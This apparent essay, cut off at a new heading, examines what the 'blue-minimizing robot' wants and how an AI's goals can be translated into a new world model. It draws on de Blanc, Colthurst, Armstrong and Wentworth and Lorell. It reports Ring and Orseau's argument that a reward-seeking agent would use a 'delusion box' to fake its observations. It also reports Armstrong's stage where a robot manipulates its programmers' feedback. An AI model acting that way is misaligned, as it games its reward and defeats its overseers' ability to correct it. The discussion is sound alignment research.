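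The simplest version is what the philosopher Jerry Fodor calls the crude causal theory. *Covariance II*, a chapter by Robert Cummins, explains that on this theory each occurrence of a symbol denotes whatever caused it, and the symbol in general expresses the property that reliably causes it. Blue holograms cause blue entries as reliably as blue crates do, and so do yellow things when the inverting lens is on. A blue entry would then mean "blue surface, or blue hologram, or yellow surface behind an inverting lens", and the robot could never be wrong about what is blue.

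Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the string of "or"s. Someone who sees a fox in bad light and thinks "dog" is mistaken only if their symbol means *dog* and not *dog or fox*. Both animals cause the symbol, so the causal theorist needs some other reason to say it means *dog*.

One suggestion is that only causes that operate in normal conditions determine what a blue entry means. Good light is normal and an inverting lens presumably isn't, so the yellow ball wouldn't count. Fodor's reply applies almost exactly to the lens. Even if a blue entry means "blue surface" when the lens is off, it need not keep that meaning when the lens is on. It could equally mean "yellow surface" under the new conditions, in which case the robot is right about the ball. To rule this out, we need a reason for treating the conditions without the lens as the standard that doesn't assume the entry really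 means blue.

Normal conditions also don't settle which of its causes a blue cell stands for. A crate reflects blue light, the light reaches the sensor, the blue value of a patch passes the threshold, and the robot marks the cell. The crate, the light and the blue value all help cause the entry, even when conditions are normal.

Fodor's own solution was that some causes depend on others. Foxes trigger the dog symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still trigger it if foxes didn't. So the symbol means *dog*. But for the grid robot, this test doesn't favour blue surfaces over holograms, because both trigger blue entries by sending blue light into the camera. An engineer who made the camera insensitive to blue light would break both connections. Both depend on the light. If crates stopped reflecting blue light, they would no longer trigger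 blue entries, but blue light still would. So a blue entry means "blue light is hitting this part of the sensor", and capping the camera would give the robot everything it wants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty using dogs as its example. It first assumes that we detect dogs through a single sensory pattern, then calls this unrealistic because we recognise dogs by many different looks and sounds. But the assumption is true of the grid robot, which has one camera and one threshold. Giving the robot more senses wouldn't clearly help. If dogs can trigger the symbol in many ways, there may be no one connection on which all the others depend, in which case Fodor's theory gives the symbol no content.

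In Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999), a symbol instead means the kind of thing that has triggered it in the largest share of the agent's actual encounters with that kind. Suppose the robot has met 100 blue crates and marked 80 of them blue, missing the ones in shadow, and has met ten blue holograms and marked all ten. The symbol would then mean the holograms, which triggered it 100% of the time, rather than the crates, which triggered it 80% of the time but produced eight times as many entries. Rupert would not accept this result, because he limits the theory to natural kinds, such as chemical substances. Blue surfaces and holograms are unlikely to qualify, so the theory probably doesn't apply to the robot.

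### Frogs, rabbits and designers

The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, so people can use it to measure either. Whether the tube is a thermometer or a pressure gauge depends on its function. According to teleological theories, a mental symbol likewise means whatever it has the function of registering, and it is in error when anything else triggers it.

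In animals, the function can come from natural selection. The usual example is the frog, which snaps at small dark things moving past it. In a pond these are often flies, but in a laboratory a frog will also snap at pellets. The frog is wrong about the pellet if the signal in its brain means "fly" or "food", but right if the signal means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet doesn't feed it.

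Ruth Millikan thinks the frog's signal represents food, because it helped the frog's ancestors only when snapping brought them something to eat. Karen Neander thinks it represents a small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system detects, and the system is working properly when a pellet sets it off. Fodor thinks natural selection can't determine which reading is correct, because the frogs that survived by eating flies caught them by snapping at small dark moving things.

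The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same dispute with rabbits that freeze when a dog appears because certain neurons fire. The neurons may represent dogs, or anything that looks like a dog. Millikan and others argue that only real dogs eat rabbits, so dogs are what explain the rabbits' survival. Nicholas Agar replies that the best explanation would then mention predators with certain characteristics, not dogs as such.

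The robot's laser is much like the frog's tongue. Neander looks at what the camera detects. If the camera's job is to detect blue light, it works properly in the hologram room and the blue entry is correct. Millikan looks at the conditions under which acting on the entry succeeds, which here means that there is something blue the laser can burn. The hologram then makes the entry false. But a crate covered in laser-proof blue paint also makes it false, which is odd because the crate is blue.

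Natural selection didn't produce the robot. *Fodor*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, contrasts brains with computers, whose circuits refer to a horse because a human being interprets them that way. On this view, a blue entry means whatever the designers intended, which would be dyed cells in one of Alexander's stories and blue uniforms in the other. Blue entries for the hologram and the yellow ball would both be errors. But the frog problem comes back, because the surgeons might have meant "dyed cell" or "cancer cell". If dye leaks into healthy tissue, a blue entry there is true on the first reading and false on the second.

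Wei Dai never said who built the grid robot or why, so we can't yet use a teleological theory to work out what it wants. Under such a theory, two robots with identical parts could have different goals if one came from a hospital and the other from the Department of Homeland Security. An exact copy that came together by accident would have no goal. Many people find that hard to believe, since the copy would fire at the same cells for the same internal reasons. A defender of the theory can reply that two identical tubes of mercury can measure different things.

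Fred Dretske proposed that functions can also come from learning. A trainer teaches an animal to use a symbol for dogs, and if a fox triggers the symbol after training, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered the symbol on the last day of training, so we could equally say that the animal learned "dog or fox". The same objection applies to a robot that learned to shoot blue things in a room of painted crates, since a hologram on the last day would have registered as blue. The trainer would have corrected the robot, but only because the trainer already had blue surfaces in mind, so the explanation depends on the designers' intentions again.

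### Colours that nothing has

These theories connect blue cells to paint, light or somebody's intentions. But Wei Dai specified that the cells in the model have *intrinsic* colour, which nothing in the room has.

David Lewis had a rule for what terms from a partly mistaken theory refer to. The theory gives each term a role, and the term names whatever fills that role. If nothing fills it perfectly, the term names whatever comes close enough, and if nothing comes close enough, it names nothing.

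In the robot's model, blue belongs to a cell whatever the lighting, it makes the camera mark the cell blue, and a shot removes it. Blue paint fits this description well. It reflects light the same way when someone dims the lamp, it usually makes the camera mark blue, and the laser burns it off. The hologram fits only in that it makes the camera mark blue. The yellow ball has burnable paint, but that paint makes the camera mark blue only through the lens. So "blue" stands for blue paint or something close to it, and the robot is wrong about both the hologram and the ball.

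It is harder to say what a cell stands for. A blue crate fills one patch of the image from across the room and perhaps four from close up, so the model contains more blue cells as the robot approaches, even though the amount of blue in the room hasn't changed. A cell might stand for an object, an area of surface or a direction from the camera. Each of these fits part of the role, and Lewis's rule includes no way to measure which fits best.

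Human colour vision may have the same problem. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines an Eden where apples are "gloriously, perfectly, and primitively red". This perfect redness is a simple quality spread over the apple's surface, distinct from how the surface reflects light or affects anyone's eyes. Chalmers thinks that our experience presents colours this way, but that nothing in our world has such colours. The colours in the robot's model are much like these perfect colours.

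Chalmers's main argument against perfect colours uses two communities with different visual systems. The same apple normally looks red to one and green to the other. If both see it correctly, the apple is both perfectly red and perfectly green, and by the same reasoning everything has every perfect colour. If only one community sees it correctly, nothing in the way their eyes and brains work explains why, and we would have little reason to think it is ours. He concludes that neither community sees a perfect colour that is really there.

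That seems to make all colour vision an illusion, but we still want to distinguish seeing a red wall from seeing a white wall under a red lamp. Chalmers therefore uses two standards of correctness. An experience of red is *perfectly* correct if the object has perfect redness. It is *imperfectly* correct if the object has a property that plays the role of perfect redness well enough, and this is all we normally require. The main part of that role is normally causing experiences of red. In our world, the property that plays it is probably physical, such as the way a surface reflects light.

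Chalmers writes about conscious experience, which the grid robot may not have, but his two standards apply easily to the entries in its model. By the perfect standard, no room contains a blue cell, so the robot's goal was met before it fired a shot, and shooting a blue crate does no more to achieve it than shooting a hologram. By the imperfect standard, the robot wants less of whatever normally causes its blue entries, which is usually blue paint.

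If a blue cell stands for what normally causes it, then whether the robot is wrong about the yellow ball depends on when the lens was fitted. If someone fitted it this morning, blue paint is still the normal cause, and the robot is wrong. If the robot left the factory with the lens on, yellow paint is the normal cause, and the robot is right to record the ball as blue. There is no precise moment when a new lens becomes a normal one. Chalmers describes a similar case, in which Jack and Jill have identical experiences but live among objects with different properties. The same perfect colour appears to both of them, but their experiences represent different physical properties.

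People who like blue rooms don't lose interest in paint when they learn that nothing is perfectly blue, which favours the imperfect standard for desires. An argument from Angela Mendelovici supports the other standard. She imagines someone with a symbol for being *intrinsically heavy*, a property that nothing has. On Earth, the same things always trigger the symbol, so a causal theorist may want to say that it stands for some real property of those things. But the person also infers that a heavy object would be hard to lift on the Moon, and that inference makes sense only if the symbol stands for the property that nothing has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds that she is arguing against any theory on which symbols get their content by tracking things, causally or not.

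The grid robot makes inferences like this too. It expects a shot at a blue cell to remove the blue every time, as if the blue were in the cell. It would be strange to expect this of blue light, which may come from a projector elsewhere. So we may need the intrinsic colours to explain how the robot thinks, even if we need the paint to say when its entries are correct in the ordinary sense.

Susanna Siegel criticises Chalmers's two-stage account, including what he says about Edenic concepts, in *Are there Edenic Grounds of Perceptual Intentionality?* (2013). Part of that dispute doesn't arise for the robot. Wei Dai put intrinsic colours in its model, so we don't have to examine our own experience to find out whether they are there.

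Philosophers also disagree about what colours are in the human case. *Colors and Reflectances* (Byrne and Hilbert 1997) divides the views into eliminativism, on which nothing has any colour, and three kinds of realism: dispositionalism, physicalism and primitivism. Dispositionalists hold that colours are dispositions to produce visual experiences, and the other two kinds of realist deny this. If we adapt these views to the robot, they have different implications for someone trying to help it. On eliminativism, there is nothing to do. On dispositionalism, a new camera could change which things are blue. On a physicalism that identifies colours with ways of reflecting light, only changing the surfaces would help.

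### Running the goal through the camera

In a later discussion of ontological crises, a LessWrong commenter suggested a way around these theories. The world produces the agent's map by some definite process, and the agent's values then assign a number to the map. Together, these two steps form a process that starts with the world and ends with a number. On this view, the agent's preferences were already about the real world, and we only had to learn how to interpret them.

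For the grid robot, let *f* be the process that turns a room into a grid, and *U* the robot's utility function. Leaving aside the cost of shots, the value of a room is then *U*(*f*(room)). The camera registers holograms as blue, so the room with the hologram produces a grid with one blue cell and has a value of −1. Switching off the projector raises the value to 0, while shooting the hologram doesn't change it.

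The lens shows that "the process" is too vague. Suppose the robot is wearing the lens in a room with a yellow ball and a blue crate. If *f* is the camera as its makers built it, the lens is interference, the room's value of −1 comes from the crate, and the robot is shooting the wrong thing. If *f* includes the lens, the −1 comes from the ball and the robot is shooting the right thing, which means that whoever fitted the lens changed what the robot wants.

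We could also keep one *f* for every situation and treat the lens as part of the room. Then the lens doesn't change the robot's goal, but fitting it becomes a way to achieve that goal. A room with only a blue crate has value −1, and fitting the lens raises this to 0 because the camera now registers the crate as yellow. Putting a cap on the camera would also raise it to 0. The commenter's proposal works equally well with any of these choices. To say that the lens interferes with the camera, we need to know what the camera is *supposed* to do, which the theories of content tried to explain.

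### A grid somewhere else

The remaining proposal is that a blue cell stands for part of a grid world elsewhere, rather than anything in the room. It comes from the comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* that described the robot as trying to influence such a grid. On this view, the robot cares about the grid world and merely happens to be located in ours, which doesn't exist for the robot in the same sense that the grid world doesn't exist for us. Similarly, if someone wired a chess program's moves to the controls of a crane, the program would still be playing chess, however much damage the crane did.

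This agrees with Stalnaker's definition about what the robot wants. But Stalnaker uses the grid only to say what would happen if the robot's beliefs were true, whereas the commenter treats it as a place the robot might care about. It is then unclear which grid that would be. Anyone can store nine colours in a laptop, and in that tiny world a cell's colour really doesn't depend on light or on an observer. Deleting the blue there might then count as helping the robot. But another laptop could hold a different grid, and nothing connects the robot to either one. The robot's entries come from its camera, which points at the room.

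The commenter allowed that, depending on the details of its decision-making, the robot's model might really refer to our world. In that case, they thought, the robot's values would collapse, and it might be optimising something very different or not be a consequentialist at all.

### Is this about the robot or about the word "wants"?

The table assumes that the lens is new and that the designers cared about blue uniforms. The last column lists what a helper should do in the hologram room.

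| Account | What a blue entry stands for | Is the entry for the hologram correct? | Is the entry for the yellow ball correct? | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker's definition | Takes this as given | No verdict | No verdict | Depends on what the beliefs mean |
| Crude causal theory | Anything that triggers it | Yes | Yes | Switch off the projector |
| Fodor's dependence test | Blue light on the sensor | Yes | Yes | Switch off the projector or cap the camera |
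| Designers' intentions | Blue uniforms | No | No | Do nothing |
| Lewis's near fit | Blue paint, roughly | No | No | Do nothing |
| Chalmers's perfect standard | A colour that nothing has | No | No | Do nothing |
| Joining camera and utility function | Whatever the camera process records as blue | Yes | Depends on whether the lens is part of the process | Switch off the projector |
| A grid elsewhere | Cells in another world | Not about the room | Not about the room | Nothing in the room matters |

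People who defend different rows could agree completely about the robot's wiring and the light in the room. The designers' row also depends on the robot's history, which Wei Dai left out. But no experiment on the robot would show that it wants less blue paint rather than less blue light on its sensor. So the disagreement is mostly about the word "wants". The robot is related to the room in several real ways, and the accounts differ over which of them the word should refer to.

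Chalmers similarly thinks that one perceptual experience can have several contents, each useful for explaining something different. In the robot's case, we can use the predicted grid to work out where it will shoot next. A repairer can use the designers' intentions to see what to fix, and a bystander can use the joined process to find a way to stop the shooting.

A comment under *Go west, young man!*, a post about preferences in imperfect maps, gives a human version of the problem. Someone asks you to travel west. If they want you to cover as much westward distance as possible, you should board a space station that orbits westward. If they want your longitude to be as far west as possible, you should stop just east of the line where the map wraps around. If they want you to be rich and there is a pot of gold a few miles away, you should walk to it. You can't tell which they want from the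 request alone, so you have to find out why they made it. This doesn't work for the grid robot, because its utility function contains no further reason for wanting less blue.

It would be more worrying if human thoughts had equally indeterminate contents. One philosopher in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* argues that no existing theory picks out contents as precise as we take ours to be. The relations these theories rely on connect a thought to cows, but equally to temporal stages of cows and to undetached parts of cows. We can accept this for the robot, because its symbols may work like the percent sign, which means what people use it to mean. But most of us assume that our own thoughts have contents that don't depend on anyone's interpretation, and causal theorists were looking for contents of that kind.

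## Translating the robot's goal into a better model

Wei Dai later described a second robot, which finds and collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model treats coins, sofas, people and pets as basic objects that obey high-school physics and some simple psychology, and its utility function takes a list of such objects as input. A prankster then "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The new model is far more accurate, but it contains only particles. The utility function has no rule for particles, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

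The grid robot would crash in the same way if somebody replaced its grid with an accurate model of the room. To repair either robot, a programmer would have to write a utility function that accepts the new model's states and still expresses the old goal. For coins this looks difficult but possible, because a coin is a pattern of particles, and people still want coins after learning what they are made of. A commenter replying to Wei Dai thought that parts of an old model that aren't real are much harder to handle than parts that just aren't fundamental. The grid robot has the harder problem, because no arrangement of particles is intrinsically blue.

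### De Blanc's method

De Blanc looked for a general procedure for translating a utility function U from an old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁. Because U works only on states of O₀, he proposed finding a map φ from states of O₁ to states of O₀, then applying U to the result. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means "first φ, then U".

A new state may not match any single old state, so φ gives a probability for each old state. The new utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. If φ translated some state as a blue cell with probability 0.7 and as a cell of another colour with probability 0.3, that state would have a utility of −0.7.

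The method applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite number of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probability of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix A lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc assumes that the available actions and readings stay the same when a new model replaces the old one.

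He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, so a programmer can't match "blue" in one model to "blue" in the other just because the words are the same. If the models have the same structure, φ should pair off their states exactly, and if the structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so.

To measure how close φ comes, de Blanc adds a map in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ even though it may not exactly undo φ. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. The old model simulates the new one by translating a new state with φ, applying action *x*, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, should be close to T₁ˣ. The sensor readings should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same requirements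 apply with the models swapped.

De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution *p* with an approximation *q*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) log₂( *p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*) ).

It is the extra surprise, in bits, that somebody who believes *q* will experience on average when *p* is true. If an outcome is certain and *q* gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is 1 bit. If *q* gives it a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences for all the starting states. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

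Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which gives the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply. The version here follows his description in words.)

The utility function doesn't appear in this total, so two agents with the same pair of models but opposite goals would get the same φ.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. In a 2011 LessWrong thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why he had chosen this measure of divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution is treated as the true one. Another thought that any search for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature" because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical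 problems.

An agent whose utility function depends only on its sensor readings would avoid the problem, since the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the agent might manipulate its readings instead. Some later frameworks avoid translation by defining goals without a fixed list of world states.

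### A corridor with one more position

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. Its sensor reports only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions.

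The natural answer is for the robot to stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, we might tell it to stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than in the robot's original model.

He searched for φ by hill-climbing, which means starting from random values and repeatedly making small changes that lower the total. The program found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves. The best result from ten runs was this φ:

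| New position | Old position 1 | Old position 2 | Old position 3 | Old position 4 | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ends of one corridor match the ends of the other, and the extra position in the middle is about half old position 2 and half old position 3. The agent should stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

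De Blanc remarks that translating a position and then translating it back nearly recovers the original, which is true at the ends of the new corridor but not in the middle. The middle position translates back to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and to each neighbouring position with a probability of about 0.36. The old model also simulates moves from the middle poorly. A step right from the middle puts the agent in position 4, but the simulation gives position 4 a probability of about 0.36 and the right end about 0.5. No φ could get everything right, because the old model has only four states to represent five positions.

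These errors don't affect the agent's goal, which is about the right end, because that end has its own sensor reading in both models. They would affect a goal about the interior. Suppose a programmer had told the agent to stand in old position 3 because a charging cable from the left wall reaches only that far. In the old model, position 3 is both the third from the left and the one next to the right end. In the new corridor, these are different places. Under the φ in the table, the position next to the right end has a utility of 1 and the third from the left has a utility of 0.496, so the agent would go one step beyond the reach of its cable. The old model didn't include the cable, so nothing in the structure of the two models indicated that de Blanc's method should count from the left.

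### Is a hologram a blue cell?

The same thing happens with a single cell of the grid. The old model has two states for the cell, blue and not blue. Suppose the new model has three: blue paint, a blue hologram, and neither. The robot can shoot or wait, and waiting changes nothing. A cell is never blue after a shot in the old model, but in the new one a shot removes paint and leaves a hologram unchanged. The camera reads blue for both paint and holograms.

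φ should obviously translate paint as blue and "neither" as not blue, which leaves the hologram. For the map back, suppose φ⁻¹ translates a blue cell as paint with probability 0.9 and as a hologram with probability 0.1. It translates a cell that isn't blue as "neither" with probability 0.9 and, again, as a hologram with probability 0.1. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but φ⁻¹ does have to turn a non-blue cell into a hologram some of the time. Otherwise the simulation would give no chance at all to a hologram surviving a shot, and the total would be infinite.

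With this φ⁻¹, only two terms depend on what φ does with the hologram:

| Term | Hologram translates as blue | Hologram translates as not blue |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) | 0 | Infinite |
| Shot: D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) | About 0.3 bits | 0 |

The camera term favours calling the hologram blue, because the camera reads blue when pointed at a hologram, and in the old model it reads blue only for blue cells. The shot term favours not calling it blue, because in the old model blue never survives a shot. If the hologram counts as blue, then one time in ten the simulated cell becomes a hologram, survives, and is translated back as blue. This adds a penalty of log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, for each of the two old states.

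On these numbers the camera term decides the result, but for reasons that have little to do with what the robot wants. The camera penalty is infinite only because the old model assigns zero probability to a false blue reading. If it assigned a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty would be about 6.6 bits. The total also includes a separate term for every action. If an engineer gives the robot more firing buttons, all connected to the same laser, each one adds another 0.3 bits to the penalty for calling the hologram blue. With φ⁻¹ held fixed and 22 buttons, this action penalty exceeds 6.6 bits, and the hologram is no longer classed as blue, even though the hologram, the laser and the robot's utility function are unchanged.

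A full optimisation would also adjust φ⁻¹ and might make the hologram partly blue. But the two requirements would still conflict, because the robot's old model treated what makes the camera read blue and what the laser can remove as the same thing.

Under either translation, the robot would stop shooting at the hologram, because its new model predicts that the shot will fail. The translations lead to different behavior if the robot can also switch off the projector, with a penalty of 0.1, the same as for a shot. If holograms count as blue, switching it off scores −0.1 and doing nothing scores −1, so the robot switches it off. If they don't count, doing nothing scores 0, so the robot leaves the projector running.

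### Colthurst's staircase

In 2013, Thomas Colthurst doubted that an agent would often need an algorithm to find φ. He thought that evidence strong enough to make an agent change its ontology would usually also suggest how the old and new states correspond. For example, special relativity limited velocities, but it also included rules for combining them and for turning accelerations into new velocities.

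The hologram case is harder. When the robot learns about the projector, it learns why the camera reads blue and why its shots fail, but not which of these made something count as blue for the purposes of its goal.

Colthurst's main objection was that U∘φ can accept the right inputs and still be the wrong goal. Suppose an agent lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along it as possible, so that U(*x*) = *x*. It then learns that the line has 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious φ divides the new position by ten and rounds down. Positions 0 to 9 then have a utility of 0, positions 10 to 19 have a utility of 1, and so on, so utility rises only at every tenth position. The agent would try to get from 89 to 90 but would then have no reason to continue to 99.

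Somebody replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the new utility is an average and needn't jump. In the corridor, for example, if the four old positions had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the φ in the table would give the five new ones utilities of 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. So a stochastic φ can smooth out the steps, but this doesn't establish that minimising de Blanc's total would produce such a φ for the line of 100. An average of old utilities also can't exceed the highest of them, so if the line turned out to continue far beyond the old model's last position, no φ could make the agent prefer the new stretch to the old end.

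Colthurst's own remedy is to choose among whole utility functions. The designers give the agent a prior, a distribution over utility functions that reflects how plausible each one is before the agent looks at the old goal. When several new states translate as the same old state, their average utility must equal the old state's utility. The agent picks the most plausible utility function that meets this condition.

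He gives *x*/10 as an example of a smooth answer, but it doesn't quite meet his condition. Positions 0 to 9 should average 0, and under *x*/10 they average 0.45. The average for every other group of ten is also 0.45 too high. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this without changing the agent's preferences.

The prior has to come from what Colthurst calls meta-preferences, which here are preferences about translations. One might prefer smooth utility functions, in which states that are one action apart have similar utilities. One might also prefer functions that respect symmetries in how the agent's actions work, or that a short, fast program can compute. Colthurst thinks mathematics can suggest such standards but the designers have to supply them. He imagines a robot that avoids risks with some resource X and then discovers another resource, Y. Unless it learns that X and Y are interchangeable,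 only its meta-preferences can make it careful with Y, and he says there is no predetermined right answer about how careful it should be.

These standards help more with the line than with the hologram. Colthurst's condition takes φ as given, so somebody has to decide whether a hologram translates as a blue cell before taking the average over all states that translate that way.

### When blue things stop going together

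Stuart Armstrong treats such cases as *model splintering*. His *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021) starts from the idea that most labels describe bundles of features that usually occur together. Happiness, for example, usually occurs with smiling, a sense of well-being, and saying "I am happy". But a person whose face muscles are frozen can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. Model splintering occurs when the features stop occurring together and the label no longer fits well. Reward splintering occurs when an agent's reward depends on such a label.

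Armstrong's main example is an AI that gets a reward when people click a button to say they were happy with a conversation. In its training data, the people who click are nearly always the people who smile, so clicks and smiles explain the rewards almost equally well. Later it talks to people who smile and leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. The AI now has two possible goals, and its training data doesn't determine which one it should pursue.

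If a robot learned its job in a room of painted crates, any of three features would have explained its rewards: blue paint, blue light on the camera, or blue that the laser can remove. The hologram puts blue light on the camera, but it has no paint and the laser can't remove its blue.

Armstrong's formal version resembles de Blanc's, since the new reward for a situation must equal the old reward for the corresponding situation. But de Blanc looks for the best map, while Armstrong wants the agent to notice when several simple, natural extensions of the reward disagree. He also warns against translating in small steps. Suppose the robot moves from the room of crates to one with holograms and keeps its old model for a while. The natural extension of its goal is to get rid of whatever reads as blue, since its model has no other category. When it later learns to distinguish paint from light, its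 goal about blue readings carries over easily. If it had learned that distinction before leaving the first room, it would have seen two candidate extensions. Armstrong therefore wants the agent to compare each new model directly with the one it was trained on, so that its goal doesn't depend on the order in which it learned things.

*The blue minimising robot and model splintering* applies this to the surgical version of Alexander's robot. The robot notices that most of the blue things that earn it rewards are cells with other features in common, which a surgeon would recognise as signs of cancer. The match is imperfect because some healthy cells are blue, some cancerous ones aren't, and some dye floats freely in the body. The robot also gets a low reward when it blasts too hard. It concludes that its reward may be a noisy approximation of a reward for destroying cancer cells. Until it knows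 more, it pursues a cautious mixture of the possible goals, and as soon as it can, it asks its programmers which one they meant.

In the more ambitious later stages, the robot finds that its programmers' answers have systematic biases and starts to rely on idealised versions of them. Eventually it can predict and manipulate whatever the programmers would say, so their feedback no longer gives it information. It then stays permanently cautious and extends its goals by itself, using what it has learned about extending them. Armstrong says that none of this would happen naturally, so designers would have to build it in. He thinks it might be possible because people do all of these things, at least imperfectly. A commenter on the post describes it as the "idea of a potential approach" rather than a finished theory. Armstrong later worked on the problem under the name "concept extrapolation",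 which he discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

A cautious rule can still lead the robot to interfere with things. The simplest such rule judges each option by its worst score under any of the possible goals, and Armstrong suggests a softened version of this as a starting point. Suppose the grid robot is unsure whether its goal is less blue paint or less blue light. In the hologram room, doing nothing scores 0 on the first goal and −1 on the second, while switching off the projector scores −0.1 on both. The worst scores are therefore −1 for doing nothing and −0.1 for switching off the projector, so the cautious robot switches it off. The rule only takes into account the goals on the robot's list, and leaving other people's holograms alone isn't one of them.

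Asking the programmers works only if they already had an answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. More questions help with the first kind. A surgeon, for example, knows that the target is cancer and that dye is only a marker. The programmers' preference is of the second kind if they never thought about holograms and could reasonably go either way. Their answer would still settle what the robot does, but they would be making up their minds as they gave it.

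### Does a translation find the old goal or choose a new one?

A mathematical result from Wentworth and Lorell (2025) helps show when a variable in one model can be translated into another model. In *Natural Latents*, they consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of the second agent's, knowing only that the second agent's variable fully explains how the two observations are related.

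They prove that the first agent's variable must meet two conditions, and that these are enough. First, once one knows the variable's value, neither observation gives any further information about the other. Second, one must be able to work out the value from either observation alone. The second condition is necessary because the other agent might use just one of the two observations as its hidden variable, and the first agent's variable has to be recoverable whichever one it uses. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once one knows the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant one.

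For the grid robot, the two observations are whether the camera reads blue and whether a shot would change the reading. In a room of painted crates, the two always agree. Either one is enough to work out whether a cell is blue, and once that is known, there is nothing more to learn about the other. So "blue" meets both conditions. Any better model that makes the same predictions about the crates and explains how the two observations are related must therefore contain enough information to recover "blue".

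Holograms remove this guarantee. The better model now predicts that the camera will sometimes read blue when a shot would change nothing, so the two models no longer make the same predictions. No new concept could exactly replace "blue" either. If paint, holograms and bare walls all occur, anything that one can always work out from either observation alone never varies, so it can't explain why the observations are related. The theorem allows for small errors, as Wentworth and Lorell emphasise, so a concept close to "blue" could still work well where holograms are rare.

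A translation may still exist even without a guarantee. The better model can easily express both "blue paint" and "blue light on the camera". The problem is that both match the old goal wherever the old model was right.

A translation recovers the old goal in situations where the things the old model treated as one still go together, such as coins in a house, the right end of the corridor, or painted crates. When those things no longer go together, translating the goal requires a choice between them. The old goal still limits that choice, since a robot that wanted more blue paint after its upgrade would clearly have a different goal. But whether the robot should switch off the projector depends on something new, such as the number of firing buttons, a preference for smooth functions, or a programmer's answer. If the programmer had a definite purpose all along, the robot can discover it, but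 that purpose is the programmer's goal and was never in the grid.

Wei Dai suspected that there might be no principled way to translate goals between ontologies. A commenter saw the opposite problem, because far too many translations would still have the coin-collecting robot pick up coins in the kind of house it was built for. Both could be right about the hologram room, where at least two translations fit the robot's old goal and that goal gives no reason to prefer either.

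## Goals defined without a fixed list of world states

The grid robot's goal needs translating because its utility function takes only grids as input. If the goal instead concerned something that stays the same when the model changes, or something the agent could look for in any model it learned, nobody would have to choose a translation map after each upgrade. Proposals of this kind replace the grid with sensor readings, a description to match, propositions or computations.

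### Camera readings

Suppose the robot's utility is minus the number of blue patches in its camera image. The camera delivers nine colours whether the robot's model contains cells, surfaces or particles, so the utility function stays defined.

De Blanc rejected such goals because designers care about more than readings. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes Ring and Orseau's argument about a delusion box, a device that an agent can program to alter its own observations. An agent rewarded through its observations can use the box to receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Without the box it averages a lower reward, *r*. If the agent gives probability P to the box's existence, using it is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most *r*P + (1 − P). The box is therefore the better choice whenever P is above 1/(2 − *r*), which is about 0.83 if *r*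 is 0.8. The agent can explore until it is almost certain that the box exists, so Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will use it. They argue the same for agents that want to reach a goal defined by their observations, and for agents that want to predict their next observation.

A lens cap is a delusion box for a robot that wants fewer blue readings. If the robot understands what a cap does, it will cover its camera and leave the crates alone. Wei Dai's robot cannot form this plan because its model doesn't include a camera. A robot with a goal about readings would therefore have to be built differently, although the two would behave alike in a room of painted crates with no lens cap.

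Even this goal sometimes needs translating. If a repairer installs a camera that has sixteen patches or also detects infrared, somebody has to decide what counts as a blue reading on the new camera.

### A description to look for

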